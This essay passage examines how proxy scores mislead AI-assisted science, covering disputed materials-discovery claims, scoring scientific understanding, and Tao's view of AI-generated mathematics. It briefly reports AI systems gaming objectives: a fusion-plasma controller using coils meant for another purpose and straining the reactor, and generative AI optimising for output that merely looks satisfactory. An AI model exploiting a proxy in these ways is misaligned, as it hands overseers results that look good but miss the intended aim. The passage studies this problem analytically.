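*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, had found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. A crystal counts as stable if its computed energy is lower than that of any combination of other compounds containing the same atoms. Otherwise it would tend to break up into those compounds. The computed energy is a proxy for whether chemists can make the crystal and does not measure whether it is useful.

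In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined samples of the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They object mainly that the calculation assumes absolute zero and so ignores entropy, which favours disorder at the temperatures where chemists make most such compounds. One prediction, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium in separate positions in the crystal. The two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix at random, producing a variant of a known compound. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random from the list of stable crystals and could match each to a known structure. They counted more than 18,000 compounds of radioactive elements that do not occur in usable quantities.

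This flaw can inflate the number of discoveries. If any of ten similar metals can occupy the same position in a known crystal, they form 45 possible pairs, and each pair can be arranged in several orderly patterns. Many of these patterns may have a low computed energy and count as separate new crystals, although a chemist who tried to make them would get disordered mixtures.

Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind stood by its claims. Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies* reports that laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This shows that the method can identify real compounds, but it doesn't show how often, because the 736 are not a random sample of the predictions.

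A separate dispute concerns A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley. Its robots mixed and heated powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays. A program then analysed the pattern to assess whether the intended compound had formed. In 2023, Berkeley Lab announced that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the materials A-Lab made were new. They thought about two thirds were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, rather than the ordered versions A-Lab was trying to make. The X-ray patterns of the two can be very similar, so a good match with the intended compound is weak evidence unless somebody has also checked whether known compounds match just as well.

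VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a human could analyse the X-ray data better than the program had. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In 2026, the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) published an *Author Correction*. They had removed one compound that was in the program's training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and calling four inconclusive. They explained that "new" had meant new to the system that predicted the compounds, not necessarily new to science.

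The two groups still count successes differently. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the corrected total includes partly disordered versions of the intended compounds, which Leeman's group regards as different materials. The critics were right that A-Lab had not shown it had discovered 41 materials new to science, but it did show that robots can plan and carry out this kind of synthesis largely by themselves.

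Di Gianluca and colleagues also tested the underlying proxy. They chose 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and tried to make them by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Only three compounds were both new and had a predicted ordered structure. Ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted structure. The size of the entropy that the predictions neglect helps explain this. At 1,000 °C, randomly mixing equal amounts of two elements can lower the free energy by about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt for each atom involved. In one of the databases, 31 of the 34 compounds were either stable by less than half that amount or not stable at all.

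Some of the failed syntheses might succeed with a method other than arc melting. The same kind of calculation can also work much better on well-understood compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that searched only one such family and made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted. A proxy's record in one part of the candidate space is therefore a poor guide to its reliability elsewhere.

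### Publication counts

Competition between scientists can select for errors, as a computer search can. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath (2016) modelled a community in which the laboratories that publish the most are the most likely to have their methods copied. In the model, one hypothesis in ten is true. Suppose a careful laboratory detects 80 per cent of the true hypotheses and mistakes about 5 per cent of the false ones for true. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, it publishes 80 true findings and about 45 false ones.

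When a laboratory uses the least careful methods the model allows, two thirds of the false hypotheses it tests appear to be true. It publishes 80 true findings and 600 false ones, more than five times as many papers in total. It also tests more hypotheses, because each takes less effort. As its methods spread, the share of published findings that are false rises from 36 to 88 per cent. Nobody has to cheat or even know that careless methods bring success. Smaldino and McElreath found that repeating published experiments slowed the decline in rigour but did not stop it, even when laboratories were heavily penalised for failed replications.

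Real universities don't hire people purely by counting their papers, so the decline should be slower than in the model. But Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed six decades of studies in the social and behavioural sciences. The studies' average chance of detecting a small effect was only about 24 per cent and had not improved, as one would expect if careful methods brought little reward.

In Goodhart's problem, people still want the original aim and would be disappointed to learn that the proxy no longer matched it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (not the author of the result on Arrow's theorem) describes a further step in *Value Capture* (2024). People often start with rich values that they can't fully put into words, then enter an institution that offers a simple, usually numerical version of those values, and gradually let that version guide their decisions. For example, a scientist who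 wanted to understand cells may come to want citations. Once the measure has become someone's aim, they have no reason to check whether it still matches the original one.

Simple measures can be useful, since they can let strangers compare their work and help people whose goals are vague. Nguyen accepts that they have uses, and he thinks it can be good to adopt a simple goal temporarily, as players do in a game. He objects that institutions design their metrics to work for everyone, so the metrics cannot fit what a particular person or field cares about. His argument shows that value capture is a danger, but he does not measure how often it happens to scientists.

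### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again. In the example with normal errors, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.6 the first time but only 2.3 on average the second time, because the lucky error is not repeated. Repeating measurements before choosing can also improve the choice. With 2,000 measurements, testing 2,000 candidates once each gives a winner with an expected true value of about 2.4, while testing 1,000 candidates twice each and choosing the best average raises it to about 2.6.

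This works only if the new errors are independent of the old ones. The A-Lab team's reanalysis used the same X-ray patterns as the program, and these were not enough to identify four compounds, however carefully people read them. X-rays also distinguish poorly between elements with similar numbers of electrons, so a second X-ray pattern might lead to the same mistake. Measuring the product with a different technique would be a better check.

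Mathematicians can sometimes use a score that errs in only one direction. Georgiev and colleagues did this when they asked AlphaEvolve for the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns. They divided the solid into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81. They estimate the true volume at 1.84, and the best earlier candidate at about 1.77. This score can understate the volume but never overstate it, so a search cannot gain by exploiting its errors.

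For one result on another problem, one AI system derived a formula for the size of AlphaEvolve's construction, and another translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A checked proof removes nearly all doubt about whether the stated result is correct, but people still have to state the right problem. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) says that mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve are responsible for designing scores that reflect "the intended mathematics".

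Physical experiments are harder to exploit than simulations, but they too reveal only what somebody thought to measure. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to control the plasma, an extremely hot gas, inside an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable, which the physicists had thought impossible for such a program, but it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team then retrained the program without those coils. The experiment had measured the plasma's stability correctly, but nobody had told the program to protect the reactor.

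Experiments are also too slow to score every candidate. Di Gianluca's group tested 34 compounds, while GNoME's list of stable crystals has 380,000. A search on that scale has to rely on a proxy that is quick to compute and keep experiments for the candidates that score best.

Using several measures helps if they fail for different reasons. Di Gianluca and colleagues also had a model that predicts from a compound's composition how likely its atoms are to be disordered. It gave all three of the new ordered compounds a probability of 0.20 or less, and nine of the ten disordered ones a probability above 0.5. A chemist who used this model alongside the computed energies could have avoided most of the disordered compounds. But another nine compounds with a probability of 0.20 or less still broke up into mixtures of other substances. SAGA's antibiotic search with fixed objectives likewise produced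 molecules that were good only on the measures it used.

Stopping a search early is a less dependable remedy. In the example with rare faults, stopping after 100 candidates gives a better result than going on to 1,000. In the example with normal errors, stopping early only makes the result worse. A very high score may reflect a fault or a real discovery, and researchers cannot tell which from the proxy alone. To know when to stop, they have to test some of the leading candidates with a better method during the search and check whether those results are still improving.

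## Whether understanding and explanation can be scored

Drug researchers can check a proxy against patients' recovery, but a search for explanations has no such obvious check, because people disagree about what an explanation should achieve. Carl Hempel, an influential philosopher of explanation, thought that understanding was a subjective by-product of research and of no concern to the philosophy of science. If he was right, an objective function for science could ignore it. But *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) points out that hardly any scientist would deny that understanding is an essential aim of science.

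### What it takes to understand something

An explanation answers a question about why something is so. Hempel thought it did this by deriving the fact from laws of nature. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine disciplines and found this kind of explanation only in theoretical physics. Causal explanations were common in all of them except mathematics. Biologists, psychologists and engineers also explain things by their function, as when a biologist says that the heart has valves to prevent backflow.

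According to the philosopher Henk de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to people if its qualities help them to use it. They can show this by recognising the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of molecules that move faster when heated can tell that a sealed can may burst in a fire, because the molecules will hit its walls harder and more often, raising the pressure.

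Kareem Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) treats understanding as knowledge of explanations. On this account, people understand why the can bursts if they know the correct explanation, ideally because they have compared it with plausible alternatives. They understand better as they learn more of the relevant explanations and how these fit together. Khalifa doubts that understanding requires any abilities beyond those needed for this knowledge.

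Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017) raises a difficulty for accounts that tie understanding to truth. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas, whose molecules have no size and do not attract each other. No such gas exists, but Elgin calls the idealisation a "felicitous falsehood" because it displays features that real gases share and leaves out others that hardly matter. Khalifa's defenders can reply that physicists know that the size and attraction of the molecules make little difference in a thin gas, which is true, and do not believe the falsehood itself.

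This dispute affects how to score explanations. A score that deducts points for false assumptions would rank the ideal gas law below the van der Waals equation, which is more accurate because it accounts for the molecules' size and their attraction to each other. But the ideal gas law explains equally well why a heated can bursts, and it is easier to use.

### A computer's design and a human explanation

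In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, began using a computer to search for new experiments with entangled photons. Particles are entangled if measurements on them agree in ways that separate descriptions of each particle cannot explain. Krenn explains the dimension of entanglement with colours. A pair of photons has two-dimensional entanglement if both can turn out red or both can turn out green, and three-dimensional if both can also turn out blue.

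*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called Melvin. Melvin placed crystals, beam splitters and other laboratory equipment on a virtual table at random, computed the resulting quantum state, and reported any state with the required entanglement. It also added useful arrangements to its stock of parts. Many of its designs worked but were hard to understand.

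In one search, Krenn allowed the program Melvin two crystals, each of which could emit a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. He assumed that together they could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) reports that Melvin found 21 kinds of entanglement in about 50,000 hours of processor time. Twenty were within the assumed limit, but one had ten dimensions. Melvin's objective was to find states with different kinds of entanglement, so it recorded this one like any other, but Krenn noticed it because he had thought it impossible.

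After days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the design used a technique from a 1991 experiment by Leonard Mandel's group. Krenn had not known about the technique, and nobody had used it to create entanglement. Mandel's group had set up two crystals so that either could emit a pair of photons, and one photon of the pair would follow the same path whichever crystal emitted it. It is impossible to tell which crystal a photon on the shared path came from, so its partner is in a superposition of two possible paths.

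*Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) explains how to create entanglement in this way. One of its experiments has four crystals and four paths, with a detector at the end of each path. The photons differ in polarisation, the direction in which light vibrates.

| Crystal | Polarisation of its photons | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horizontal | a and c |
| 2 | Horizontal | b and d |
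| 3 | Vertical | c and d |
| 4 | Vertical | a and b |

The experimenters count only runs in which two crystals emit a pair each and all four detectors register a photon. Only crystals 1 and 2 together, or crystals 3 and 4 together, fill all four paths. Crystals 1 and 3, for example, send two photons along c and none along b. The four photons in every counted run are therefore all horizontal or all vertical. Nothing reveals which two crystals emitted them, so both possibilities remain in superposition and the photons are entangled.

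A reader who follows this can predict, without calculating, that this version of the method must stop at three dimensions. De Regt's criterion describes exactly this ability. Four paths can also form the pairs a–d and b–c, so two more crystals could add a third possibility, but there is no fourth way to pair the paths. The physicists also saw that an older, widely used source of entangled photons was the simplest case of the same idea. Arlt, Krenn and Gu (2025), in *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted*, have since found ways to use it between distant places.

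In their 2022 article, Krenn and colleagues draw on dozens of scientists' accounts to distinguish three ways in which computers can contribute to understanding:

- As a computational microscope, a computer shows people what no experiment can yet show them. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for example, revealed new functions of the sugars attached to it.
- As a resource of inspiration, it produces something surprising that people then explain. Melvin did this. So did a search for crystal structures of ammonia under high pressure, which found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers had expected NH₃. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a familiar process in acids and bases, and could then apply the idea without simulations.
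- As an agent of understanding, the computer itself would generalise what it found and apply it to new cases. They had found no example of this by 2022.

In the first two cases, people do the understanding. Melvin's search deserves much of the credit for the new technique, since without it the physicists would have had no strange design to explain. But understanding the design did not change its score.

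### Rewarding designs that people can read

Physicists had needed weeks or even months to explain such designs. Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*, therefore built a program, Theseus, whose designs would be easier to interpret. It represents an experiment as a network. Each dot is a path, each line is a possible pair of photons, and each line has a weight, written ω. The program minimises

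L = (1 − F) + α|ω|₁,

where F measures how close the result is to the desired state, with 1 for a perfect match, and |ω|₁ is the total size of the weights. The number α sets how much this total counts. Theseus also removes lines one at a time and adjusts the remaining weights, as long as F can stay above 0.95.

In one case, the target was a state of six photons with three possible outcomes. Earlier work had shown that experiments of this type could not produce it perfectly. Theseus began with 135 lines and reduced them to a small network that gives each desired outcome a weight of ω and a single unwanted outcome a weight of ω³. Probabilities depend on the squares of these weights, so if ω is 0.5, the unwanted outcome makes up about 2 per cent of the runs that count. Lowering ω to 0.1 reduces that share to 0.003 per cent, but about 25 times fewer runs count. Once the physicists saw how this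 worked, they could extend the method to more photons and more dimensions without further computing.

The size penalty is a proxy for how easily people can interpret a design. It worked well here, but partly because the team already knew how to read such networks. A physicist who had never seen the notation would learn little from a small network, even though its score would be the same.

### An oracle that predicts everything

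Krenn and colleagues open their 2022 article with an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. Scientists would find the oracle very useful, but they would still want to know how it made its predictions.

Suppose a theory that chemists can use and an oracle whose workings they cannot follow make exactly the same predictions. Any objective function computed from the predictions alone must score the two equally. If chemists gain understanding from the theory but none from the oracle, no such function can measure understanding.

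Something similar can happen with simulations, even though people wrote their equations. Astronomers know the main forces that shape galaxies, and their simulations reproduce what telescopes show. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, argue that understanding galaxies also means knowing which features matter, why they matter, and how to convey this to others. De Regt and colleagues describe a simulation that did provide such insight, in which a black hole tears a star apart. Such events can give off visible and ultraviolet light, for reasons that were unclear. In the simulation, a bubble of gas forms around the star, and the bubble's surface is at the right temperature to emit this light. An astronomer who knows about the bubble can begin to reason about other such events without running the simulation again. Mathematics has a similar problem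 with computer-checked proofs that nobody can explain.

### Unification and compression

The oracle argument doesn't rule out scores that use more than a theory's predictions, such as a score that rewards unification. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Boyle's law describes how a gas's pressure depends on its volume, and Graham's law describes how fast different gases spread. The theory that gases consist of moving molecules explains both laws, whereas an oracle that only lists predictions doesn't reduce the number of unexplained facts.

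Facts are hard to count, though, because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one fact. In 1981 Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead. In his account, the best explanations derive many conclusions from few patterns, and each pattern must be strict enough that people cannot use it to derive whatever they like. These requirements can conflict, and Kitcher gave no general formula for weighing them.

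If understanding is information compression, as Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes, it could be measured in bits. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats his theory as a complement to de Regt's account, and notes that a good data visualisation can both compress information and make a model easier to reason about.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward for compression progress, the number of bits a learner saves by finding a new regularity in past observations. Suppose the observations are 1,000 binary digits, and the learner notices that the second half repeats the first. Storing the first half and an instruction to repeat it takes perhaps 520 bits, so the reward is about 480 bits. A learner that already knew about the repetition gets nothing. Random digits also earn nothing, however long the learner studies them, whereas a program rewarded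 for seeking out whatever it cannot predict might watch them forever. Because the reward depends on what the learner already knows, it resembles understanding more closely than a fixed score for a theory does.

A short description can still fail to explain. When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole is as long as its shadow, and we can calculate either length from the other just as easily. But the pole explains the shadow, not the other way round. Kitcher replied that anyone who explained heights by shadows would need another pattern of argument to explain the heights of objects that cast none. One could also add experiments to the data being compressed. If people shorten the pole in some and light up the shadow with a lamp in others, the shortest description of the data will probably be one in which poles produce shadows.

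The shortest theory may also be too hard to use. Quantum mechanics covers most of chemistry with a few equations, but de Regt and colleagues report that chemists usually gain understanding from qualitative theories that approximate it. Storing these theories takes extra bits without making predictions more accurate, so discarding them would improve a score based only on length. A penalty for long calculations would help, but the length of a calculation depends on who does it and with what tools.

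### Testing people instead of theories

Objective functions in science usually score an output, such as a design or a theory, while understanding belongs to a person or a community. This is why the score of Melvin's design didn't change when physicists figured out how it worked. But people's understanding can also be scored, as teachers regularly do.

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, want to do this systematically. They regard understanding as an ability, so an examiner should look at what someone can do and need not ask what happens inside them. The same test could then serve for people, AI systems, and people who work with AI systems. It has three levels:

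| Ability | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Finding relevant facts | What is the charge of the electron? |
| Constructing an explanation | Why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate? |
| Working out what a change would do | What would happen to the period of a weight on a spring if the spring were stiffer? |

The score is a weighted count of correct answers. Suppose one student answers nine questions correctly at the first level, five at the second and one at the third, while another answers five correctly at each level. With equal weights, they tie at 15. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the first student scores 22 and the second 30. Barman and colleagues want experts in each field to write the questions.

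The third level, which covers "what if" questions, is worth testing separately because a correct answer about the actual world may reflect only memory. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes language models' difficulty with these questions to training data that mostly describe what happened.

An oracle that predicted the result of every experiment could say what would happen to the weight if the spring were stiffer, without explaining anything. It is a counterexample to Barman and colleagues' claim that anyone who can answer such questions should be able to answer "why" questions too, so the examiner has to ask both kinds. By their account, a machine that also gave good explanations in every context would understand. De Regt's concept of understanding does not depend on subjective awareness, as the podcast Brain Inspired notes, though people who think that understanding requires conscious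 experience would object to crediting the machine with it.

Krenn and colleagues had proposed a different test in 2022, in which a person or machine teaches a theory to a student. A referee then questions teacher and student separately, and the teacher passes if the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail because of a poor student, and that a teacher would pass if both gave equally bad explanations. They prefer to test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions each time, and to test the teacher separately.

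Their version can serve as an objective function for explanations, with the students' average improvement as the score. An explanation that raises the average mark from 40 to 70 scores 30, while a printout of the oracle's predictions that raises it to 42 scores 2. A search with this evaluator would be slow because each candidate needs new students, but many chemical experiments are slow too.

The test is harder to apply to new discoveries, because nobody knows the answers yet. Barman and colleagues suggest that researchers list open "what if" questions, record the answers an AI system gives, and score them once the correct answers are known. That might take decades, and it would mainly test predictions.

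Testing individuals also misses some of what a community understands. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) stresses that no single person holds scientific understanding, and that it does not last unless people pass it on. An examiner could question a whole research group and let whoever knows the answer reply. Someone would then have to give the group's successors the same test to find out whether the understanding had lasted.

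### Different questions and different listeners

The best explanation depends on the question. "Why did this patient recover on the drug when another patient did not?" may call for an answer about the patients' genes. "Why did this patient recover on one drug and not on another?" calls for an answer about the drugs. De Regt and colleagues describe a similar variety in engineering. Some models of accidents trace a single line of causes, which is convenient for assigning blame. Others show the interactions among many parts of a system, which is more useful for improving safety. Asking which kind explains an accident better makes little sense without saying what the explanation is for.

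The audience matters too, because a theory that a specialist finds intelligible can be useless to a beginner. De Regt and colleagues still think we can test objectively whether a theory is intelligible to particular scientists in a particular context. The score is a function of the explanation, the question and the audience, and we can use it to rank explanations once the question and audience are fixed.

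A single score for all audiences raises Kuhn's problem again, with audiences in place of criteria. If one explanation helps experts more and another helps beginners more, their ranking depends on how much weight each group gets, and no test of understanding can determine those weights.

Philosophers have also argued that understanding, unlike information, cannot simply be passed on by telling someone. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a child hears from someone reliable that faulty wiring burned down the family's house. The child now knows why the house burned down, but does not understand why, having no idea how wiring could start a fire. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* likewise describes the step from having an explanation to understanding as a cognitive achievement in its own right. Khalifa could answer that the child has a little understanding and needs more of the same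 kind of knowledge, for instance that damaged wires can overheat.

On either view, an automated search does not produce understanding just by printing a correct explanation. The recipient still has to work to understand it, and only a later test can show whether they have. For example, after a lesson about wiring, a teacher could ask the child whether the fire would have started if the electricity had been off.

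### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand an explanation would take much less work than testing them, but *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) gives reasons not to trust their answers. Experiments show that people prefer explanations that are simple, broad, reductive and quantitative. Reductive and quantitative explanations tend to make people feel that they understand, but this feeling does not always match what they can explain. A search that kept the highest-rated explanations would therefore select for those that make people feel they understand, whether or not they do.

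People can also feel that they understand something because others do. In one study, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. People who search the internet for explanations tend to overestimate their own knowledge, as do students who answer test questions with help from AI. Messeri and Crockett use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the mistaken belief that one understands something in depth. They warn that scientists can fall for this illusion when they treat a model built for prediction as if it explained the process behind the data.

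They describe two further illusions. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test easily. The earlier spread of online studies narrowed social science in a similar way, leading researchers to use more questionnaires and fewer measures of behaviour. In the illusion of objectivity, scientists believe that an AI tool has no standpoint or represents every standpoint, although it reflects its training data and its developers.

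Much of the evidence about false feelings of understanding comes from online participants and students, so it does not show how often AI misleads working scientists. It is still a strong reason to use examinations instead of ratings. But an examination would not reveal the illusion of exploratory breadth, because every researcher in a field could answer the exam questions perfectly while the whole field neglected questions that its tools handle badly.

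### Which arguments rule out a score

The oracle argument rules out measuring understanding by predictions alone, and questions and audiences vary too much for a single neutral measure to serve all purposes. Better engineering will not remove either limit. But neither argument rules out a score for a particular audience and set of questions.

The other two arguments show only that most current scores measure the wrong thing. Understanding belongs to people, and people cannot acquire it just by receiving a correct sentence. Both points are good reasons to test what people can do after working with an explanation. Unification and compression can help a program choose explanations worth testing, as the size penalty did in Theseus.

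Even a good test would be a proxy, because understanding includes the ability to deal with new cases and any test covers only some of them. If a search used the same questions repeatedly, it would come to favour explanations that prepared people for those questions and nothing else. Someone would have to keep writing new questions, which itself takes understanding. There is also no agreement on what a perfect score should require. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, accept that understanding comes in degrees but argue that even ideal understanding does not require grasping, novel predictions or transparency.

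The best questions may also be ones nobody can yet ask. After publishing their explanation of Melvin's design, Krenn's group counted the ways to combine different numbers of photon sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. According to Krenn's account in Dharna and colleagues, an online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory, the mathematics of networks. This match led to the networks that Theseus uses. A 2016 exam on the technique could have covered crystals, paths and polarisation, but nobody would have known to ask about networks.

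## Mathematics when proofs arrive without understanding

Mathematicians have an almost perfect evaluator in proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a proof. A theorem is very unlikely to be false if Lean has accepted its proof, whereas a chemist can't be as sure that a high-scoring crystal exists. So if mathematicians still lack something after Lean accepts a proof, the reason isn't an error in the score.

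### Tao's five attempts to state a goal

In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao gave a public lecture on how mathematicians should respond if AI becomes able to do much of their research. In the written version, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao does not argue about whether this will happen. He assumes that it will, and asks what mathematicians want from their work. His list, which he calls partial, contains these goals:

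- solving unsolved problems
- developing new theories, structures and techniques
- understanding the world
- building and sustaining a community of mathematicians
- training the next generation, who will guide the subject later
- adding to a shared body of knowledge
- creating works of lasting beauty

In the past, progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique. Others then adopted it, taught it and wrote textbooks about it, and sometimes the theory proved useful elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore aim at one or two goals and leave the rest unstated.

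De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true. Weinreich (2026) adds in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, an essay that opposes any use of AI in mathematics, that a paper therefore certified its author's understanding. Counting theorems was a tolerable way to measure understanding as long as nobody could produce a theorem without it.

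Tao expects AI to break the connection through Goodhart's law, for two reasons. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at doing well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. AI companies also profit from achievements that are easy to announce, such as solved problems. Tao then tries to write down the aim of one item on the list, problem solving, to show what the old proxies left unstated.

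The first goal he tries is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. Mathematicians knew long before AI that this goal fails, because the easiest way to pursue it is to produce wrong solutions. Mathematicians with public email addresses have received a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

The next version requires people to verify the solutions too. Proof-checking software can do this, but a program may then produce a long, correct proof that nobody understands, including whoever prompted it. When Tao wrote, a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably correct, but a substantial number had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and several submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves.

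Tao therefore adds that the mathematical community must be able to understand the results. He found that AI systems wrote with nearly flawless grammar but explained trivial steps at length and hurried past the new ideas. Better writing would solve only part of this problem, because a proof can also be "too slickly written". When people write up a proof, readers can often see from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma where the writer struggled, and so know where to slow down. As a young man, Tao annotated a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain in frustration, but he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

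The fourth version also requires other mathematicians to digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work, since even a correct and readable proof may otherwise change nothing. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, which current AI tools mostly do not reveal. But Tao thinks authors and their tools cannot achieve acceptance by themselves, because it depends on editors, referees and readers.

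The fifth version adds that the result must enter the definitive theory of its field. Mathematicians restate an important theorem in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students. Tao calls this canonicalization and considers it the slowest and most valuable stage. AI depends on it too, because the models learned from theories that mathematicians had reworked this way.

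Tao puts a question mark after this final version. He arrived at it by imagining results that would satisfy the current objective and still disappoint people. SAGA's analyser improved the search for antibiotics in much the same way. But SAGA could add only objectives that a program could compute, which rules out most of what Tao added.

The mathematician William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that Tao quotes that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", not by filling a quota of theorems and proofs. On this view, even a correct proof of a famous theorem is a means to that understanding.

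Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that to convey understanding, a proof should show how the assumptions lead to the conclusion, which parts handle the main difficulty, and which parts are new or routine. Readers can then judge how the argument might extend to other problems. They can also trust it more, because people who know the strategy can often repair a mistake, such as a wrong sign, that might otherwise ruin a long calculation.

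### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Tao warned in August 2026 that mathematicians might soon have a major result with a verified proof that no human could explain, and by November they had one.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the prime numbers. A smooth formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 78,628, an error of about 130. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the error is less than √x ln x/(8π), which is about 550 when x is a million. A computer can check this bound for particular values of x, but showing that it holds for all of them requires a proof.

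On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge had guided the approach but said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no accompanying paper.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. The communities had to establish four things:

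- The formal statement is right. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

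The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton had questioned this kind of certainty in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), because checkers are software and have bugs. They reported that a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another well-known problem about numbers, had passed both Lean's own checker and an independent one.

That concern was reasonable in the summer of 2026, when AI systems had become good at finding such bugs. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, responded by writing a checker and a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem (*Riemann con leche*, Breitner 2026). The communities used this checker and another of the same kind on the Riemann proof. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, as most of mathematics does.

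DeMillo and Lipton's concern about definitions is harder to remove. Leonhard Euler stated that for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, the result is 0. Euler had not ruled such solids out, and mathematicians took about a hundred years to find a definition that did. A checker would accept a proof that used the wrong definition. This matters a lot when an AI system writes the formal statement itself, but much less for the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement was in the library before the proof existed.

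A second proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft written entirely by a human, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians could read it, unlike Alpöge's proof, which was correct but which nobody could read. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated Masullo's draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the proof failed because it relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

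### What mathematicians learned from it

Mathematicians learned from the proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that they had already proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". The new proof established the conclusions of all these results at once.

Almost everybody had expected the hypothesis to be true, though. A mathematician who was already 99 per cent sure had only 0.08 bits of uncertainty left, so on Lindley's measure they learned very little from the certificate. DeMillo and Lipton similarly write that a machine-checked proof transmits a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". They add that no one goes through the literature deleting the word "if", and that the interesting conditional results were valid anyway. This seems too dismissive, because hundreds of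 results that depended on the hypothesis can now support unconditional theorems, which they could not do while it was unproved.

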